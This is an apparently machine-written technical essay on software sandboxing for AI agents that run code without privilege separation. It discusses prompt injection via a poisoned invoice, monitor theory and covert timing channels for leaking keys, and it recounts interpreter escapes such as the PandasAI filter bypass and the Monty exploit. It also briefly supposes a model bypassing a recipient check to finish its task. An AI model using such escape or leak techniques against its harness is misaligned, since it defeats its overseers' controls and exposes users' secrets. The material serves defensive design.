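# Software-enforced sandboxing of tool-using AI agents without privilege separation

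## Agents whose tools and code run at one level of privilege

Software-enforced sandboxing uses software to confine another program. The confining software may interpret the program and carry out only certain operations, inspect it before it runs, or add checks to its machine code at compile time (software fault isolation). Most computers instead use privilege separation, in which the hardware or operating system enforces a division between code that may access protected resources and code that may not. The processor and operating system give each program its own compartment and stop it when it tries to reach outside.

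Many AI agents run without privilege separation. A language model writes code, and the code runs inside the same program that holds the user's passwords and keys. Any barrier between the code and those secrets has to be enforced by software.

### The agent loop and the harness

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can call tools and read their results. The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, runs the loop, holds the credentials and carries out the tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own machine. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. If the model responds with a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory, the harness performs it, appends the output to the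 prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer with no tool call. A single user request can take hundreds of calls.

So tool output ends up in the same text as the instructions. Codex attaches a role to each message (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), and the role only indicates how much weight the content should have. A processor can refuse to execute memory marked as data, but no marking in a prompt can prevent the model from following a sentence in a file as a command. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting text into data that the agent will read, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction.

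### What processors and operating systems normally provide

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder start with the simplest form of the usual barrier. An extra register in the processor holds two numbers, a base and a bound, and the hardware checks every memory reference against them. A program with a base of 4,000 and a bound of 1,000 can use the thousand or so locations from 4,000 upwards, and a reference to location 9,000 fails. The register would give no protection if the program could load new numbers into it, so the processor also keeps a privileged state bit and allows changes to the register only while that bit is on. Only one program, the supervisor, runs with the bit on. An ordinary program can turn it on only through an instruction that, in the same step, hands control to the supervisor at a planned entry point, so the ordinary program never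 runs with the privilege itself.

Current machines refine the same scheme. The supervisor is now the operating system's kernel, and the bit distinguishes kernel mode from user mode. Page tables, which the kernel maintains, have replaced the base and bound. They translate each address a program uses into a location in physical memory, and an address without an entry maps to no physical memory. Each running program, or process, normally has its own page tables, so it has no address for another process's private memory. To open a file or send anything over a network, a process must make a request to the kernel, which allows or refuses it largely based on the user account the process runs under.

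These protections separate processes from each other and from the kernel, but they normally don't separate code within a process. Two functions in the same process share page tables and an account, so either can read whatever the other can.

### Four settings where the barrier is missing

The plainest case is model-written code that runs inside the harness's own process. Some agent libraries have the model write its actions as a program instead of as structured requests. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a tutorial for the company's smolagents library, explains that code can nest one action inside another and keep a result, such as an image, for later use, and that models have seen plenty of code in training. By default, the library runs this code in the user's own environment, through an interpreter that Hugging Face rebuilt. The interpreter limits imports to a list from the user,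 caps the number of operations and performs only operations that Hugging Face defined in advance. Hugging Face reports no damage in its own use but still calls the arrangement "not watertight". For example, if the user permits a harmless image package, the model's code could save pictures until the disk is full.

NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes an attack on a weaker arrangement. The company's red team examined an application built on PandasAI, a library that turns plain-language questions into Python and runs the result. The library filtered the code for dangerous operations before running it, but crafted questions got past the filter and ran commands on the machine. The maintainers released fixes in July 2024 and confirmed in November that these dealt with the original demonstration. Five days later, NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that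 worked despite the fixes. This is evidence against filters laid over the ordinary Python interpreter, but it does not show how well a rebuilt interpreter would do.

Plug-in tools can also share one language runtime, the program that executes code in a language such as JavaScript. According to *Plugin internals*, the agent program OpenClaw loads native plug-ins into its own process, where they add tools, messaging channels and background services to one central registry. A plug-in that fetches the weather may then share memory with one that handles a mail account. OpenClaw instructs its users to treat plug-ins as trusted code, and an entry in a public advisory database, GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), places even a plug-in's ability to run system commands inside the trusted boundary. OpenClaw therefore does not claim to withstand a hostile plug-in. Codex has a related gap, mainly in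 what its sandbox covers. The sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must enforce their own guardrails.

Hosting companies can create the same situation on a larger scale. A server may run programs for many customers, its tenants, in one process under one operating system account and rely on the language runtime to keep them apart. A flaw in the runtime can then expose one customer's data to another, whereas on a laptop it would expose the owner's data to the owner's own agent. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to minimize shared mechanisms because each is a potential path for information between its users.

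Many microcontrollers, the small processors in appliances and sensors, have no page tables, and the simplest have no memory protection at all, so any instruction can write to any address. Large commercial systems were once in a similar state. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder counted IBM's Disk Operating System among the "unprotected systems" and warned that features which catch mistakes do not amount to security. An extension loaded into a kernel, such as a device driver, is also unconfined, even on hardware that separates privileged from unprivileged code, because it runs with the kernel's privileges. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) explained that code in supervisor state could refer to any memory unchecked, so every part of the operating system had to be correct for the whole to resist attack. Anderson thought it virtually impossible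 to establish that correctness for a typical system, which had more than 100,000 instructions.

### Why people accept the lack

Agents run their tools and code at one level of privilege mostly because separation adds overhead to every call. Starting a process takes much longer than calling a function, and starting a virtual machine usually takes longer still, which adds up when an agent runs hundreds of snippets for one request. Each separate process or runtime also takes memory, which a host with thousands of tenants must supply even while most of them are idle. Linux, macOS and Windows have different sandboxing facilities, whereas an interpreter written in Python runs wherever Python does. On a chip without memory protection, the hardware can't isolate code, so software has to.

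Developers also use a single level of privilege because it is convenient. Hugging Face offered a remote service for running the code in an isolated container, but it required an account and a key. At the time, it also did not work with several agents at once, because a call from the remote code to another agent was "a mess" to arrange. This problem does not arise when the agents and code share memory. Developers do sometimes choose separation despite the inconvenience. OpenClaw, for example, also has a design for remote workers that hold no standing credentials and reach the model only through the main program.

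### The invoice agent

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to process its invoices. A single Python process contains the harness, the key to the firm's mail account and two functions. `read_invoice` returns the text of an invoice, and `send_mail` uses the key to send a message. A clerk asks the agent to add up this month's invoices and mail the total to the accounts department. One of the invoices comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the others to an outside address. The model reads this invoice and writes a Python snippet, which the harness is about to run in its own process.

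The snippet is the guest, the code to confine, and the harness is the host, the program that has to confine it. The host gives the guest two host functions, `read_invoice` and `send_mail`, which are the guest's only intended way to affect anything outside. A policy defines which actions the guest may take. A sensible policy here would let the snippet read this month's invoices and mail the accounts department, and forbid everything else.

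A sandbox that enforces this policy must keep the snippet from reading the mail key, which is in the same memory, and from opening files or network connections directly. It must also keep the snippet from altering the host functions or the checks in front of them, and from mailing anyone except the accounts department. An escape is any access the snippet gains that the policy denies. Limits on time and storage should also stop the snippet from running forever or filling the disk. Ordinary Python enforces none of these restrictions on code inside the process. No sandbox of this kind will detect a wrong total in the snippet's message to the accounts department, because the policy permits the message and does not cover the arithmetic.

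### Faulty code, injected instructions and a model's own aims

How strong the sandbox has to be depends on why the snippet misbehaves. The model may have made an error, such as mistyping the address or writing an endless loop. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* rates the risk of a harmful error as low but says that models have attempted dangerous commands while trying to help. A modest barrier will stop most faulty code, because such code isn't designed to exploit weaknesses in the sandbox.

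Prompt injection involves an adversary, in this case the person who wrote the poisoned invoice. That person can take time to prepare the text and send many versions, but has to work through the model and may never see what the snippet did.

A model could also pursue an aim that its operator did not set. For instance, it might try to bypass the check on recipients because the check keeps it from finishing a task. The model writing the snippet is then the adversary, and it can use the error message from each failed attempt to revise the code that the harness runs next. A model that someone has tampered with or trained to cause harm, a possibility that Hugging Face also raises, would be in the same position.

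Anderson drew much of this distinction for human users. The systems of 1972 gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against deliberate penetration. Anderson's "malicious user" had legitimate access and could program the machine, and so could use the computer itself to break in. Restricting such a user to an interpreter reduced the threat but didn't remove it, since the user could still probe for flaws with nonsensical parameters or unexpected interruptions. An agent that writes code closely resembles this user. A designer can calculate the effort of guessing a password, but Saltzer and Schroeder point out that it is very difficult to estimate reliably the effort of defeating a system by finding an error in its implementation. Any estimate made for human attackers would need revising for a model that searches faster.

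### Reference monitors and confused deputies

To guard against malicious users, Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a running program makes to data, other programs or devices against what its user may do, including whether the user may write or only read. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test. A recipient check inside `send_mail`, the obvious candidate in the invoice agent, fails all three conditions by itself. The snippet can tamper with the check by changing the list of permitted recipients in memory. It can also bypass the check by taking the key and contacting the mail server directly. Even if the check is only ten lines long, its correctness depends on everything else in the process, which people would also have to analyse and test.

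Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every access to every object be checked. They also warn about saved results. If the harness reuses a saved approval for a message, a later change to the recipient or to the policy can go unchecked.

The trusted computing base is the set of all parts that must be correct for the confinement to hold. For the invoice agent without a sandbox, that set includes the snippet, which is the code that needs confining. A good sandbox removes the snippet and the model from the set, leaving the interpreter or other confining software, the host functions and the libraries they call, the operating system and the processor. Anderson considered doing the monitoring in software. He thought that "programmed interpretation" might suit some applications, but he favoured hardware for general programming, for efficiency.

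Even a monitor that checks every access can approve the wrong one. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could run a compiler there and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had a licence to write to any file in its home directory, so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Every check had worked, but the compiler held authority from both the user and its own licence and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file.

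`send_mail` is a deputy of this sort. It holds the firm's key and takes the recipient's address as plain text from the snippet. If it accepts any address, the attacker gets the invoices without access to the key.

Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants its use. The Tymshare compiler would have held one capability for the statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output, and it could not have opened a file by name alone. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capability systems differ fundamentally from systems that check permissions. They also gave the first formal definition, for a programming language, of freedom from confused-deputy attacks. The invoice snippet could receive an object that can only mail the accounts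 department, so the snippet would not supply an address. Within a single process, though, only the language prevents the reference from being forged. If the snippet can look inside the object and extract the key, the object no longer limits where the snippet can send mail.

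## What theory says a software monitor can enforce

Suppose for now that the invoice snippet cannot tamper with the harness. The harness can inspect every call to `read_invoice` or `send_mail` before carrying it out, and stop the snippet at any point. Even this ideal monitor cannot enforce every policy, because it can observe only what the snippet has done so far in a single run.

### Safety properties

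In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what such a monitor can enforce. The theory treats a run as a finite or infinite sequence of steps, which can be as small as memory accesses or as large as calls to host functions. The monitor watches the steps and ends the run if the next one would break the policy. Firewalls, operating-system kernels and Anderson's reference monitor all work this way.

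The monitor has three limits. It has to judge each run without information about the other runs the program could have made. It can't allow a violation on the assumption that later steps will repair it, because the program may stop before reaching them. And it has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Any policy that fits these limits is a safety property, a requirement that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, policy P is a safety property if every run that breaks P starts with a finite sequence of steps after which every possible continuation also breaks P.

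"Never mail anyone outside the accounts department" is a safety property, because a run violates it at the first such message and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. "Process every invoice eventually" is not one, because any unfinished run could still get to the remaining invoices. Adding a deadline turns such a requirement into a safety property, though the monitor may still be unable to enforce it. Schneider's example is a guarantee that no user waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program doesn't enforce this guarantee, because time keeps passing while the user waits. If the deadline counts the program's own steps instead, halting the program works because it also stops the count.

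A monitor of this kind can therefore enforce only safety properties. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) narrowed the set further by considering whether the monitor's own intervention violates the policy. For example, a policy that every run must write a log entry before it ends is a safety property, but a monitor that can only end runs would violate it by stopping a snippet that had not yet written its entry.

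### An automaton for the invoice agent

Schneider described enforceable policies with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, one or more of which are starting states, a set of input symbols, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and symbol. The monitor feeds the automaton one symbol for each step the program is about to take. If the automaton has a transition for that symbol, it makes the transition and the monitor allows the step. Otherwise, the monitor stops the program.

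One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. The invoice agent could have a similar policy, "no `send_mail` after reading a confidential invoice". The automaton for this policy needs two states. It starts in `clear` and moves to `exposed` when the snippet reads a confidential invoice.

| State | Next call | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| `clear` | `read_invoice`, ordinary invoice | allows it and stays in `clear` |
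| `clear` | `read_invoice`, confidential invoice | allows it and moves to `exposed` |
| `clear` | `send_mail` | allows it and stays in `clear` |
| `exposed` | `read_invoice`, any invoice | allows it and stays in `exposed` |
| `exposed` | `send_mail` | has no transition, so stops the snippet |

In the harness, this comes down to one variable and a short check before each call:

```python
def before_call(name, invoice=None):
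    global state
    if name == "send_mail" and state == "exposed":
        stop_snippet()
    if name == "read_invoice" and is_confidential(invoice):
        state = "exposed"
```

The variable has to persist across snippets, because an agent may run several for one request and the model reads the output of each before writing the next. If the harness reset the variable after each snippet, the model could read a confidential invoice with one snippet and paste its text into a message with the next. The variable should stay `exposed` for as long as the invoice text, or anything the model wrote after seeing it, remains in the prompt.

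The automaton also has to recognise every way of reading an invoice or sending a message. Schneider warned that a program may offer many ways to send, some buried deep inside it. Recognising them all is much harder when the agent has a general-purpose tool. *Tether* (2026) gives an example policy that forbids uploading a file copied from a protected one, unless the copy has since been rewritten. The policy can express this rule directly if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, but can only approximate it if the agent has a generic shell tool, because the monitor then receives only a command string.

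The facts behind each decision need to be reliable too. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate for tool calls that uses facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's claims. In the invoice agent, `is_confidential` should check the firm's records and ignore any label in the snippet. Some conditions have no such record to check. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, contrasts a daily cap on payments, which a program can check exactly, with a ban on mailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Someone or something has to judge whether a message contains personal information and will sometimes be wrong, so the guarantees hold only as far as those judgments are right.

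### Why information flow is not a property of one run

The automaton is probably stricter than the firm wants. If even one of this month's invoices is confidential, the snippet cannot mail the total the clerk asked for. The firm would rather permit any message that reveals nothing about the confidential invoice, but no monitor that watches a single run can enforce exactly that policy.

Two snippets might each read a confidential invoice for £8,000 and then email the accounts department the word "Received". The first always sends this word, while the second sends "Received" for amounts below £10,000 and "Noted" for larger ones, so its message reveals something about the amount. Both runs make identical calls with identical contents. The snippets differ only in what they would have sent if the invoice had been for £10,000 or more, and neither run includes that case.

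In Schneider's argument, the set of all conceivable runs pairs every message with every invoice, so observing a message reveals nothing about the invoice. Removing runs until each remaining message matches its invoice creates a leak, although every remaining run was also in the larger set. Removing runs can never break a safety property, so the absence of information flow cannot be one.

A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy, as the automaton does when it stops both snippets, but it will then stop some harmless programs too. Tracking which values derive from which invoice, as some experimental agents do, can reduce the number of harmless programs it stops.

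### Monitors that edit and programs that rewrite

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can change a program's sequence of actions rather than only stop it. A suppression automaton can drop an action and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. An insertion automaton solves the logging problem above by writing the missing entry before it ends the run.

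How much a monitor gains from suppressing and inserting actions depends on what counts as enforcement. Ligatti and colleagues require soundness, meaning that all behavior visible from outside obeys the policy, and transparency, meaning that the monitor preserves the meaning of runs that were already acceptable. Under their strictest version of transparency, the monitor must pass on each action of an acceptable run before considering the next. Under this version, if the program might do anything, suppression and insertion add nothing to the power to stop the program, and the monitor can enforce exactly the safety properties.

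The extra powers matter under a looser version, in which the monitor may change a run as long as the result is equivalent. One of their examples is a San Francisco cable car whose passengers must show a ticket either before or after boarding. If a passenger boards first, a monitor that can only stop the run must either allow the boarding, though the passenger may never show a ticket, or stop a run that might have become acceptable. A monitor that can insert actions can add the ticket showing immediately. Showing a ticket twice does no harm, so this preserves the meaning of acceptable runs.

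Agents often cannot use the looser version. A model normally needs the result of one tool call before it chooses the next, and many calls have irreversible effects. Ray considers the policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives, but a gate that must allow or block each call immediately cannot. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a compliant run. Ray proves that such gates can enforce only a strict subset of the policies that edit automata can. A designer can make some of the remaining policies enforceable by changing what the host function does. If `send_mail` put messages in an outbox and returned "queued", the harness could hold them until the end of the request.

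Before a program runs, a rewriter can turn it into one that obeys the policy. If the original already obeyed the policy, the new program must be equivalent to it. Hamlen and colleagues show that a rewriter can enforce some policies that no monitor can, including an information-flow policy that keeps the existence of a file in a directory secret. A program satisfies this policy if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program does so, but the rewriter doesn't need one. It changes the program so that every listing of the directory omits the file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file and doesn't change the behavior of programs that would have ignored it anyway.

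The invoice harness could do the same without modifying the snippet, by offering a version of `read_invoice` that returns only ordinary invoices. The snippet would never receive the other invoices, so it couldn't leak them. This is a strong reason to limit what the host offers, where the task allows it. Rewriting also has limits. Hamlen and colleagues prove that if programs are equivalent when they halt on the same inputs, no rewriter can enforce the policy that a program must halt on at least one input.

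### Keeping the guest away from the monitor

All these results assume that the monitor works as designed. For Schneider, this means that the monitor must receive a true and complete account of the program's steps, and the program must not be able to change the automaton's state or transitions. Ligatti and colleagues observe that a monitor whose code or data the program can corrupt will not "be able to enforce any meaningful properties", and that isolating it requires either a safe language or support from the operating system.

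Without help from the operating system, a monitor can enforce a policy only if software prevents the guest from overwriting the monitor or jumping past it. In ordinary Python, the guest can tamper with the automaton's `state` variable as easily as with the recipient check inside `send_mail`.

Both conditions are themselves safety properties. Any violation of "never write outside this region of memory" or "never enter the host except at these points" occurs at an identifiable step, so software can in principle enforce both. Software fault isolation does this for memory accesses. Schneider and Erlingsson extended the idea to arbitrary security automata in two prototypes, one for Intel machine code and one for the Java virtual machine. They merged the automaton into the program and stored its state in variables that only the added code could access. The tools that insert such code become part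 of the trusted computing base.

The theory shows that a protected monitor can enforce a given policy. Showing that a particular interpreter or compiler protects its monitor requires separate proofs or tests of that software.

### Lampson's confinement problem

A guest may also leak data without breaking any rule the monitor checks. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a service, a program someone else owns. The confinement problem is to run the service so that it cannot pass the data to anyone except the customer. Lampson allowed a program to fail under confinement, so long as it could not leak the data.

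Lampson listed ways for the service to get data to its owner. It could remember the data until the owner calls it, write it to a file, send the owner a message or encode it in the bill. It could also open and close files that the owner's program is trying to use, so that the errors carry the data one bit at a time. Finally, it could vary how heavily it loads the computer while another program detects the changes in its own speed. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, because nobody intended the system's load to carry information. With a suitable code, any nonzero effect will get the message through, even if it is faint and noisy.

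To see how much a slow channel matters, suppose the invoice snippet may also look up an exchange rate on a public website. The policy fixes the contents of the request, and an attacker can see when each request arrives. By choosing between a short and a long pause, the snippet sends one bit per call. Suppose too that it has somehow obtained a 256-bit key. It needs 256 calls to send the whole key, which takes:

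- 25.6 seconds at ten calls a second
- 4 minutes 16 seconds at one call a second
- 4 hours 16 minutes at one call a minute
- 256 days at one call a day

These rates are assumptions for illustration. Noise slows the transfer but does not stop it. If the attacker misreads one bit in ten, the channel's capacity is about 0.53 bits per call, so sending the key takes at least about 480 calls. A limit of 20 calls per request would spread the error-free transfer over 13 requests. Such a limit protects a large file much better than a key, because keys are so short. Keeping the key out of the guest's reach altogether is better, although processor side channels can sometimes expose data that the guest has no permission to read.

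Lampson's remedy for legitimate and covert channels was masking, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into those channels. The invoice harness could make one lookup every minute, whether or not the snippet requested one, so the timing would carry no information. This wastes time and requests. Where the customer can tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a less wasteful alternative. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

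Lampson also requires that a confined program have no memory between calls. A harness can give each snippet fresh variables, but the prompt still carries text from one snippet to the next. Confining an agent therefore means confining the whole series of snippets and the model that writes them.

### Whether undecidability rules out containment

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues from the halting problem that containing a sufficiently capable AI is impossible in principle. Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts.

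Alfonseca and colleagues begin by assuming that a procedure, `Harm(R, D)`, can always decide correctly whether program R harms humans when run on input D. For any program T and input I, one can build a new program that first runs T on I and then performs an explicitly harmful action. If T does no harm by itself, the new program causes harm exactly when T halts on I, so `Harm` would solve the halting problem. No procedure can do that, so `Harm` cannot exist. They conclude that the containment problem is also uncomputable, because they define containment as blocking a program when it would do harm and allowing it otherwise.

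The proof is sound, but a sandbox doesn't have to meet that definition. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), though pessimistic about confining powerful AI, also points out that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. A monitor can run the program built in the proof without predicting anything. The harmful action comes up only if T stops, and the monitor can then see that it is the next step and refuse it. Hamlen and colleagues note that monitors enforce "undecidable" policies this way, by waiting until a prohibited event is about to occur. The proof also assumes that T runs in isolation from the outside world, which is a kind of containment.

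A checker can also reject unsafe programs before they run if it is allowed to reject some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example of a program that no checker can currently certify as safe. The program searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven, is true. A checker can refuse this program because ordinary tasks, such as adding up invoices, don't require it. Pérez-Acle proves that monitoring a program as it runs can confirm every violation of a prohibition, but that no checkable set of rules can certify all the safe programs and only those. The checker can instead use a list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, while doubtful programs may be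 included or left out.

Time limits also help. Pérez-Acle shows that questions about a program's first T steps are always decidable, although a checker that is always right must run for nearly T steps on some programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) adds that a check with a step limit misses programs that do something dangerous only after that limit. The host can handle those programs by stopping the guest at the same limit.

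Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the argument that restricted programs can be verified. They replied that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or climate change would need a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, and that existing methods cannot verify such a program. This is a serious objection to verifying a whole program before it runs, but a weaker one to a monitor that checks each call, because the guest can then be written in any language and run any computation between calls.

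They are right that a monitor cannot guarantee against harm, because it refuses actions that its policy names, and "harm" does not name an action. The invoice harness can block every message except those to the accounts department, but it can't determine whether a permitted message will persuade someone there to pay a fraudster.

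## Interpreters for agent code and what has been proved about them

A monitor can check every call only if the guest cannot bypass it. An interpreter prevents bypass by never running the snippet directly on the processor. The processor runs the interpreter's machine code, which reads the snippet as data and acts on it, much as a spreadsheet program reads a formula.

### How interpretation confines a snippet

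Suppose the model has read the poisoned invoice and writes this:

```python
text = read_invoice("INV-7")
amount = int(text.split("£")[1])
send_mail("accounts", f"Total: £{amount}")
key = open("mail.key").read()
```

The interpreter first parses the snippet into a syntax tree, in which each node represents one construct. The first line becomes an assignment node that contains the name `text` and a call node, which contains the name `read_invoice` and the constant `"INV-7"`. Parsing does not run any of the code. Some interpreters then run the code by walking the tree. Others first compile the tree to bytecode, a list of simple instructions such as "look up this name" or "call this function with one argument", which only the interpreter can carry out.

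The core of a tree-walking interpreter can be very short:

```python
def evaluate(node, names):
    if node.kind == "constant":
        return node.value
    if node.kind == "name":
        return names[node.text]
    if node.kind == "call":
        function = evaluate(node.function, names)
        arguments = [evaluate(a, names) for a in node.arguments]
        return function(*arguments)
    raise NotSupported(node.kind)
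```

At the start, `names` holds `read_invoice`, `send_mail` and a few harmless functions such as `int`. To run the first line, the interpreter looks up `read_invoice` in `names`, evaluates the argument and calls the host function. The harness can put its policy check here, because the snippet has no other way to reach an invoice. The call returns the text "Amount due: £8000". On the second line, a fuller interpreter would use its own string-splitting code to get 8000. On the third line, `send_mail` checks the recipient and sends the message.

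On the fourth line the interpreter looks for `open` in `names`, finds no entry and stops the snippet with an error. It never requests the file from the operating system, so it doesn't matter that the harness's account could have read it. Stopping the snippet doesn't recall the message that the third line already sent.

The interpreter carries out every operation, so it can also count them or record which invoice each value came from, as an experimental agent called CaMeL does.

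### Building up or filtering down

The short interpreter above is safe only if every one of its branches is safe. To support `text.split`, a developer could add a branch that fetches attributes with Python's ordinary lookup. Python objects hold references to their classes, and through them to much else in the process, so that branch could let the snippet reach the mail key. A safer branch would implement strings from scratch and allow only a fixed list of their methods. When a developer builds up from nothing in this way, anything they forget is usually just a missing feature.

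When a developer starts with full Python and filters out the dangerous parts, forgetting something leaves a hole. django-moo's *Verb Sandbox Security Reference* describes such a filter in a text-based game server whose users write Python. The server gives their code a short list of built-in functions that excludes `open`, `eval` and `type`, among others. The most important omission is `type`, which looks harmless but would give the code a route from any ordinary object to the server's database classes. The filter's author had to know about that route and every other one. NVIDIA's red team twice got past a filter over ordinary Python, as described earlier. The smolagents interpreter falls in between, since it has its own code for each operation but works on ordinary Python objects.

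### Monty

Monty is an interpreter for a subset of Python. The company Pydantic wrote it from scratch in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. According to Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, Monty parses a snippet, compiles it to bytecode and runs the bytecode on its own virtual machine, without using CPython, the standard Python implementation.

Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that the interpreter has no operations that touch the host except reading the clock and getting random numbers, and the host can replace or disable both. Unless the host supplies a way to do so, a snippet can't read a file or an environment variable, open a network connection or start a process. Pydantic calls the clock a weak capability because a snippet can use it to measure elapsed time, which it would need to do to read a timing channel.

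When a snippet uses a name that Monty doesn't recognise, Monty looks it up in a table from the host. If the name belongs to a host function, Monty pauses the snippet and passes the function's name and arguments to the host. The host runs the function, and Monty resumes the snippet with the result. The invoice harness would put only `read_invoice` and `send_mail` in the table.

Monty recognises `open`, but its interpreter contains no code for reading files. It pauses and describes the requested operation, and a separate component on the host looks for a directory that the host has made available to the snippet. If none contains `mail.key`, the fourth line fails. The component opens each available directory once and performs every operation relative to it, so no path or link can lead outside that directory.

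The host can also pass in an object, with a list of the attributes the snippet may read and a list of the methods it may call. Both lists are empty by default. This is close to Hardy's capabilities. For example, the harness could pass in an object that can only send mail to the accounts department, and the snippet couldn't read the key inside it.

### Limits on time, memory and calls

Pydantic's *Resource Limits* lists the settings that keep a snippet from running forever or using up the machine's memory:

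- The time limit counts only execution, so the clock stops while a host function runs. It is off unless the host sets it.
- The memory limit counts the bytes that the interpreter requests, and is also off by default. For many operations Monty predicts the size of the result first, so `'x' * 10**12` fails before it takes any memory.
- The recursion limit stops a chain of nested function calls at 1,000. The host can change it but can't remove it.
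- The limit on host calls stops a session after 1,000 requests to the host, which include file operations and name lookups. The host can't remove this limit either.

Earlier versions of pydantic-monty also capped the number of allocations, but the current list of limits does not include that cap. *pydantic-monty investigation* (Willison, 2026) used a coding agent to examine the release current in May and found that its limits on time, memory, allocations and recursion appeared to work.

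The default limit on host calls is high enough for the exchange-rate channel described earlier to leak a whole key.

A companion page, Pydantic's *Resource limits*, lists where the limits fall short. Monty reads the clock only at every 256th bytecode instruction, and a single instruction can take a long time, such as one that sorts a long list. Many long operations check the clock themselves, but some don't, so a snippet can run past its limit. In a few cases a snippet can run without ever reaching a check, and then only the host can stop it. Pydantic provides a host-side deadline for this, but sandboxes on the user's own machine have none by default. After a time or memory limit stops a snippet, Monty's record of which objects are in use may be wrong, and a later snippet in the same session may appear to work while using corrupted data. Pydantic tells hosts to discard the session, but its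 software doesn't do this automatically.

### The escape of 2026

Leaving an operation out of the interpreter protects the host only if the interpreter works as designed. In spring 2026 Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret on a server running Monty. *Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026) reports that an entrant did so in less than 48 hours by making the server run code of the entrant's choosing.

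The escape combined two bugs. Monty's garbage collector, which frees the memory of objects that a program can no longer reach, could free an object that was still in use. Rust would normally have limited the damage, but Pydantic's developers had written a small part of the interpreter in Rust's `unsafe` mode, in which the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks, and that part relied on assumptions that the garbage collector broke. Hewitt thinks that without the `unsafe` code, the collector's fault would almost certainly have caused only crashes or wrong results. The snippet used only ordinary Python, but the bugs let it perform operations that Monty doesn't provide.

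Pydantic fixed the fault, rechecked the remaining `unsafe` code and ran a second contest from the end of May. Nobody escaped, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*. This is moderately encouraging. The first contest drew almost 1.5 million requests, but from only about 650 network addresses, and a program that sends thousands of variations on one idea tests little more than that idea. Pydantic also greatly extended Monty's coverage of Python over the summer, and the contests didn't test code added after they ended.

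Pydantic also changed where the interpreter runs. Prefect, a company that builds on Monty, had pointed out in Pydantic's announcement of the second contest that an escape from an embedded interpreter compromises the host. The Python and JavaScript versions now run each session in a separate worker process, and only the Rust version can still run the interpreter inside the harness's process. A worker starts without the host's environment variables and can't read the harness's memory, so an escaped snippet can't get the mail key from either. But the worker runs under the application's operating-system account and can open any file that account can. By default, the host also reuses a worker for up to 1,000 sessions, so a snippet that takes one over could spy on later sessions. Pydantic recommends a fresh worker for each session when users don't trust each other.

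So Pydantic, which makes Monty, no longer relies on the interpreter alone. One reason it gives, on the package page for version 1.7.0, is that no worker can be fully crash-proof against hostile input (Pydantic, 2026).

### MicroPython inside WebAssembly

Another way to guard against faults in an interpreter is to run it inside a second software sandbox. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) describes a package that does this. Willison develops Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data. Datasette's plug-ins run with the application's full privileges, and Willison wanted a way to run similar code without those privileges.

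The inner layer is MicroPython, a small Python interpreter originally written for microcontrollers. Willison's package contains a version compiled to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format whose programs can reach only their own memory and the functions the host gives them. Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly, provides the outer layer. The compiled interpreter is 362 KB, including the code compiled from 78 lines of C that pass calls from the snippet to the host functions.

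MicroPython would normally start, run one snippet and stop, which would lose the agent's variables after every step. Willison keeps them by having the interpreter call a host function that waits for the next snippet. Wasmtime enforces a memory limit and a budget of "fuel", which runs down as the program executes. Willison set the default at 20 million units but isn't confident that this is right.

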